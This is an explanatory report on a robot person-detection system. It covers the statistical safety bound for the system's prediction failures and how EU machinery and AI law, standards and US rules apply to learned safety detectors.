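The researchers estimate $P(F)$ from the recordings of the test person. Successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so a failure in one usually continues in the next. Treating all predictions as independent would make the estimate look far more certain than it is. The researchers therefore measure how long failures persist and reduce the number of cases accordingly. For example, if 50,000 predictions contained only as much information as 500 independent ones, they would use 500 in the calculation. The resulting upper limit for $P(F)$ is 1.3%. It is this high partly because each prediction has 130 spheres, any of which can fail.

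For $P(D \mid F)$, they take the 436 failed predictions and replay them in simulation. Each time, they put the person at a random position and angle within 10 metres of the robot, which is at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement. In 265 billion placements, the robot touched the person four times after the shield had approved the movement. Allowing for chance at the required confidence raises the four to about 21.5, so the upper limit is 21.5 divided by 265 billion, or 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three numbers gives

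$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

By the same arithmetic, the placements represent about 23 million hours of operation. But they contain only 436 different failures, each replayed about 600 million times on average. More replays make the estimate for these 436 failures more precise, but they can't show what would happen when prediction fails for another person, who may lunge or stumble in a way the test person never did.

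Some of these movements couldn't have appeared in the test. The researchers removed all recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 metres per second, because the standard assumes that nobody moves faster than that. A worker who trips and throws out an arm can exceed that speed. The researchers also calculated the bound from fresh predictions, although the system reuses old ones.

The assumed exposure matters just as much. With random placement, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the failure rate rises in proportion to this time, the bound would exceed the PL d limit at 2.5 minutes per hour and reach 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, in the range of PL b, at 20 minutes. Random placement also ignores the link between how people move and where they are. In a real cell, people reach, bend and twist most where they load parts or clear jams, so the movements that are hardest to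 predict may happen closest to the arm.

The bound counts four contacts as 21.5, so it is at least five times the best estimate. It also counts any approved contact as dangerous, however gentle, although the shield in the 2024 paper can permit contact below an injury threshold. These cautious choices protect against bad luck in the sampling. The 99.999% figure doesn't account for the chance that an assumption is wrong, which is much more likely than one in 100,000.

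### What is still missing for PL d

The researchers call the bound necessary but not sufficient for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the arrangement of channels, self-tests, faults that disable several components at once, and systematic and software errors. The researchers' system has a single channel with no backup, so it can't by itself meet the requirements for a fault-tolerant architecture.

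The rate that PL d permits has to cover the whole safety function, and prediction errors alone use 95% of it. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for faults in the cameras, computer, controller and brakes. The controller in the first section's example, at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would exceed that by itself.

A safety function also needs a guaranteed maximum delay, and the researchers leave establishing one to future work. The whole computation takes a median of 66 milliseconds on a fast desktop computer, including 45 for the two novelty scores. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the computer has to work on several images at once. A hand moving at 2.0 metres per second covers 13 centimetres in 66 milliseconds.

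They also connected the system to a real arm. In every trial the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't report the number of trials. This setup used one camera with a depth sensor instead of two ordinary cameras. Its depth errors may be quite different, so the bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ doesn't apply to the robot in the demonstration. A factory would have to recalibrate the spheres with its own cameras and workers and then repeat the estimate.

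## European law on machine learning in safety functions

From 20 January 2027, companies may have to let an independent body examine a learned person detector for robots before they sell it in the European Union. The duty applies to systems with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the law doesn't define. Lawyers, trade associations and testing companies disagree about whether it includes models that stop learning before they are sold, as most detectors do.

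### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The duty comes from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. In *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, Launer and Karrasch (2026), lawyers at Osborne Clarke, a firm that advises machine builders, point out that there is no transition period. The regulation applies to a robot cell first supplied on or after 20 January 2027, even if an identical cell was supplied under the old directive the day before. A factory that builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

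Annex III contains the health and safety requirements. The risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as a self-evolving machine changes. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if doing so could be dangerous, even during a learning phase. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command".

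A detector that silently misses a crouching worker breaches the literal wording of the last requirement, because it is no longer fully effective and gives no stop command. But under the annex, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible. The annex sets no permitted miss rate. Numerical targets such as performance levels come from technical standards.

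The regulation also requires records that could help accident investigators. A machine must be able to log which versions of its safety software are uploaded, for five years after each upload. If the machine is self-evolving, it must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. An investigator could then establish which model was running when a worker was hurt, but might lack the camera images, which the regulation doesn't mention. Both kinds of record serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks for them, so an injured worker couldn't use this provision to obtain them.

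### When an independent body has to be involved

Most manufacturers assess their own machines and attach the CE marking themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the requirement covers only those systems, so the notified body would examine a built-in person detector but not the gripper.

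Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers of Part B products can still do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised, and a product that complies with them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without such standards, Part B products need a notified body too.

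Gorenflos López (2025), who works for VDMA, the German machine builders' association, describes the three procedures for Part A in *Regulierte Intelligenz*. The notified body can examine a sample product, and the manufacturer then ensures that the rest of the production matches it. The notified body can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system. The third procedure is to examine one individual machine, which would suit a robot cell built only once.

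Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the products still have to meet any new requirements. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, so the notified body doesn't have to repeat the whole examination.

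### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Developers usually freeze a detector's weights before they sell it, so it doesn't change unless someone installs an update.

The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* treats such a detector as self-evolving. Its working definition covers any software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. Its example is a camera that detects people around robots. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, from the testing company Intertek (2025), also reads the term more broadly than many engineers might expect. It bases the classification on the system's ability to adapt rather than on when it learned, so a model with fixed parameters can count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs.

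Launer and Karrasch take the opposite view and exclude any system that is fully trained and no longer developing. So does *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation by Metalltechnische Industrie, the Austrian metal industry's trade association. Both sides have a commercial interest, because the Danish institute and Intertek sell assessments that the law firm's clients and the association's members would have to pay for.

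The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading. The Austrian association also relies on recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles. In the German text that Gorenflos López quotes, the recital excludes software that can neither learn nor develop further and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed the rule by which it recognises a person. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are conceivable between the excluded software and a system that keeps learning.

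Annex III provides an argument for the broad reading. It forbids a machine to change its own rules where this could be dangerous. If a person detector kept learning in the factory, its manufacturer could hardly prove that none of the changes would be dangerous. The two entries in Part A would therefore cover very few products if only such detectors counted as self-evolving. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the ban applies only to dangerous changes, so a detector could still learn within fixed limits.

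The purpose of Part A also favours the broad reading. A category belongs there if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one of four conditions, which include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. Both of these conditions apply to a frozen detector. Freezing the weights doesn't close the gaps in its training data, so the broad reading fits the hazard better. The narrow reading is closer to the literal wording, but a manufacturer who relies on it risks having a market surveillance authority or a court disagree.

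### Separate cameras and built-in detectors

The dispute matters less for a camera sold separately. Even if it isn't self-evolving, it is a protective device that detects people, so it belongs in Part B. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards under the regulation address AI yet. Until such standards exist, the camera's manufacturer probably needs a notified body whether or not the camera counts as self-evolving.

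A robot builder may instead develop a detector and install it in its own cells. The regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently, so the entry in Part B probably doesn't apply to this detector. Ordinary robot cells are on neither list. If a frozen model isn't self-evolving, the builder could assess its own detector without outside examination, even if the detector runs the same model as the separately sold camera and misses the same people.

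### The Commission's guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. The guide will not be legally binding, but it could settle the question in practice. A group of experts from authorities, industry, trade unions and notified bodies is editing it. According to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), a subgroup with 41 members was working on AI in safety functions, and three drafting teams were to deliver texts by 12 January 2026.

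The subgroup made slow progress. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" among the subgroup's members. The subgroup's leader had written a basic proposal, and the members were still discussing comments on it.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a vendor of compliance software, describes the status of the Commission's guide on 11 November 2026. The Commission had published four chapters, on protection against corruption of software and data, seats and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. It had not published the draft on AI because the editorial group had not fully approved it. The Commission still planned to publish the complete guide in the last quarter of 2026 but had given no date. Manufacturers therefore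 had no official explanation of the regulation's central term just over two months before the regulation applied.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

The Machinery Regulation was originally going to apply alongside the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

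According to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine must meet two conditions to be high-risk: it must serve as a safety component, and the product must require assessment by an independent body. (The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.) Products in Part B of Annex I meet the second condition even where harmonised standards would let the manufacturer do the assessment. Products outside Annex I are never high-risk under this rule. If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, a built-in detector would therefore probably be exempt from both the high-risk requirements and the independent assessment.

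On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it in a law.

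*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the relevant articles. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission must adopt the rules by about the beginning of June 2028, or April to allow for an extension. In August 2026, EUROGIP wrote that these acts were still to come and that their content would determine how well the change works.

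Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, once they exist. In September 2025, Gorenflos López reported that most of the AI Act standards were due between July and December 2026 and expected most of them to be at least a year late.

### Fewer duplicate rules, and what workers may lose

The argument for the change is that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two laws for the same detector. According to the Department for the Economy, companies at two meetings in Belfast named this complexity as their main concern. A single set of rules also lets the Commission adapt the requirements to machines, which already have their own risk assessment procedures.

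The duplication was smaller than this suggests. Launer and Karrasch explain that the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine the documentation for both laws, and that the same authority would have supervised both. The economic evidence is also limited. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the changes to the Machinery Regulation and came with a supporting analysis instead of a full impact assessment, so the Commission probably never analysed them in detail.

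Workers could object that specific requirements have been replaced by rules that nobody has written yet. From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, which could be more than 18 months, a machine with a learned person detector only has to meet the present Annex III, whose requirements for control systems don't mention the quality of training data. A detector trained almost entirely on standing people would have to be safe under the general rules, but no specific rule would require its manufacturer to check the data for missing postures.

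*Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the same law postponed the high-risk requirements for all products of this kind by 12 months, so machinery would have faced a delay until August 2028 even without the move to Section B. The requirements would then have taken effect automatically, but meeting that date now depends on the Commission finishing its work on time, and the guide is already behind schedule.

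Another gap, in the duties of companies that use high-risk systems, could remain after the delay ends. Gorenflos López lists these duties under the AI Act as assigning trained staff to oversee the system, monitoring it, reporting incidents and informing employees before using it at their workplace. The delegated acts are not required to reflect the article that contains these duties, and it would fit badly into an annex about machine design. Employers still have general duties under European workplace safety law to assess risks and inform their staff, but those rules were not written with learned detectors in mind.

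The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the conditions for high-risk AI at present.

### A camera that stops the robot and a model that picks parts

Suppose a company sells a camera with a learned detector that stops a robot when someone approaches. The camera has a safety function because its purpose is to protect people. The notified body, the version log and the later high-risk requirements all concern this camera.

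Suppose the robot behind a fence uses another model only to locate and grip castings. According to the Omnibus, AI meant solely for automation or better performance has no safety function, so this model doesn't need assessment by a notified body. Even if a bad grip could throw a casting at someone, the model also isn't high-risk, because the cell as a whole isn't listed in Annex I.

The machine that uses the picking model still has to be safe. Annex III does not allow any "piece held by the machinery" to fall or be ejected, so the builder has to consider what happens if an error by the model makes the gripper lose its hold on a casting. The machine might need a stronger fence or a lower arm speed, however accurate the model is.

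Some of the rules on self-evolving machines are not limited to safety functions. For example, the control system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". On the broad reading, this rule also applies to the frozen picking model. An engineer can meet the movement-space requirement with fixed limits on the arm's reach that the model can't change. The table compares the two cases.

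| Duty | Camera that stops the robot | Model that only picks parts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, including foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes, as part of the machine |
| Examination by a notified body | Yes if self-evolving. Otherwise yes if sold separately, until harmonised standards cover it | No |
| Log of safety software versions for five years | Yes | No |
| Record of safety decisions for one year | If self-evolving | No |
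| No action beyond the defined task and space | If self-evolving | If self-evolving |
| High-risk requirements, due by August 2028 | Yes if self-evolving or sold separately | No |

Which of the two cases applies depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares. The cameras in the Fraunhofer demonstration probably have no legal safety function as long as they only assist a light barrier. If they could cancel a stop triggered by the barrier, a manufacturer could no longer plausibly describe them as a productivity aid.

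Retraining can also make the regulation apply again to a machine already in use, if it counts as a "substantial modification", which can be digital. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new safeguards that affect the existing safety controls or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If a factory retrains its person detector to recognise a new uniform, and the detector becomes worse at recognising kneeling workers, the risk has increased. The factory may not notice, and so may not realise that it needs new safeguards.

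### What the standards offer an assessor

No standard sets a pass mark that a notified body can use when it examines a learned detector. The distance formula in ISO 10218:2025 assumes that the sensor detects the person, and ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI directly but has no adequate methods for the models that are hardest to verify. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn its guidance into requirements. It was still in development in 2025, so an assessor would have to check its current status.

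Developers can also borrow from road vehicle guidance, as Kurzidem and colleagues did with the development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800. That specification helps an assessor check whether a team defined the operating conditions, collected suitable data and investigated the failures it found. It can't be used to set an acceptable miss rate for a robot arm, because cars and factories differ in speed, distance and the postures of the people nearby. Complying with it also doesn't create a presumption that a machine meets European law.

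For the picking model, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the German edition of ISO/TR 22100-5, is more relevant. It is a technical report on how machine learning affects the general risk assessment method in ISO 12100. That method is being revised. At the Commission's expert meeting in April 2026, France objected that the draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires physical barriers. The outcome could affect how easily a builder can replace a fence with a camera.

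The Commission has also had about 670 older machinery standards reviewed for recognition under the new regulation. It plans to add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, including those on AI. A builder who follows a recognised robot standard may therefore still have to show separately that the learned part is safe. For now, the assessor has to judge the evidence case by case, and two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same detector.

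### The United States

The United States has no comparable examination before sale. Federal law places the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforces this duty and has general rules on machine guards, but no standard specifically for industrial robots. The national robot safety standard, R15.06, is based on ISO 10218 and is voluntary.

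A company can therefore sell a learned person detector to an American factory without an outside assessment, whether the model is frozen or still learning. Safety then depends more on the factory's own risk assessment, although the factory usually knows less than the manufacturer about which people and postures were in the training data.
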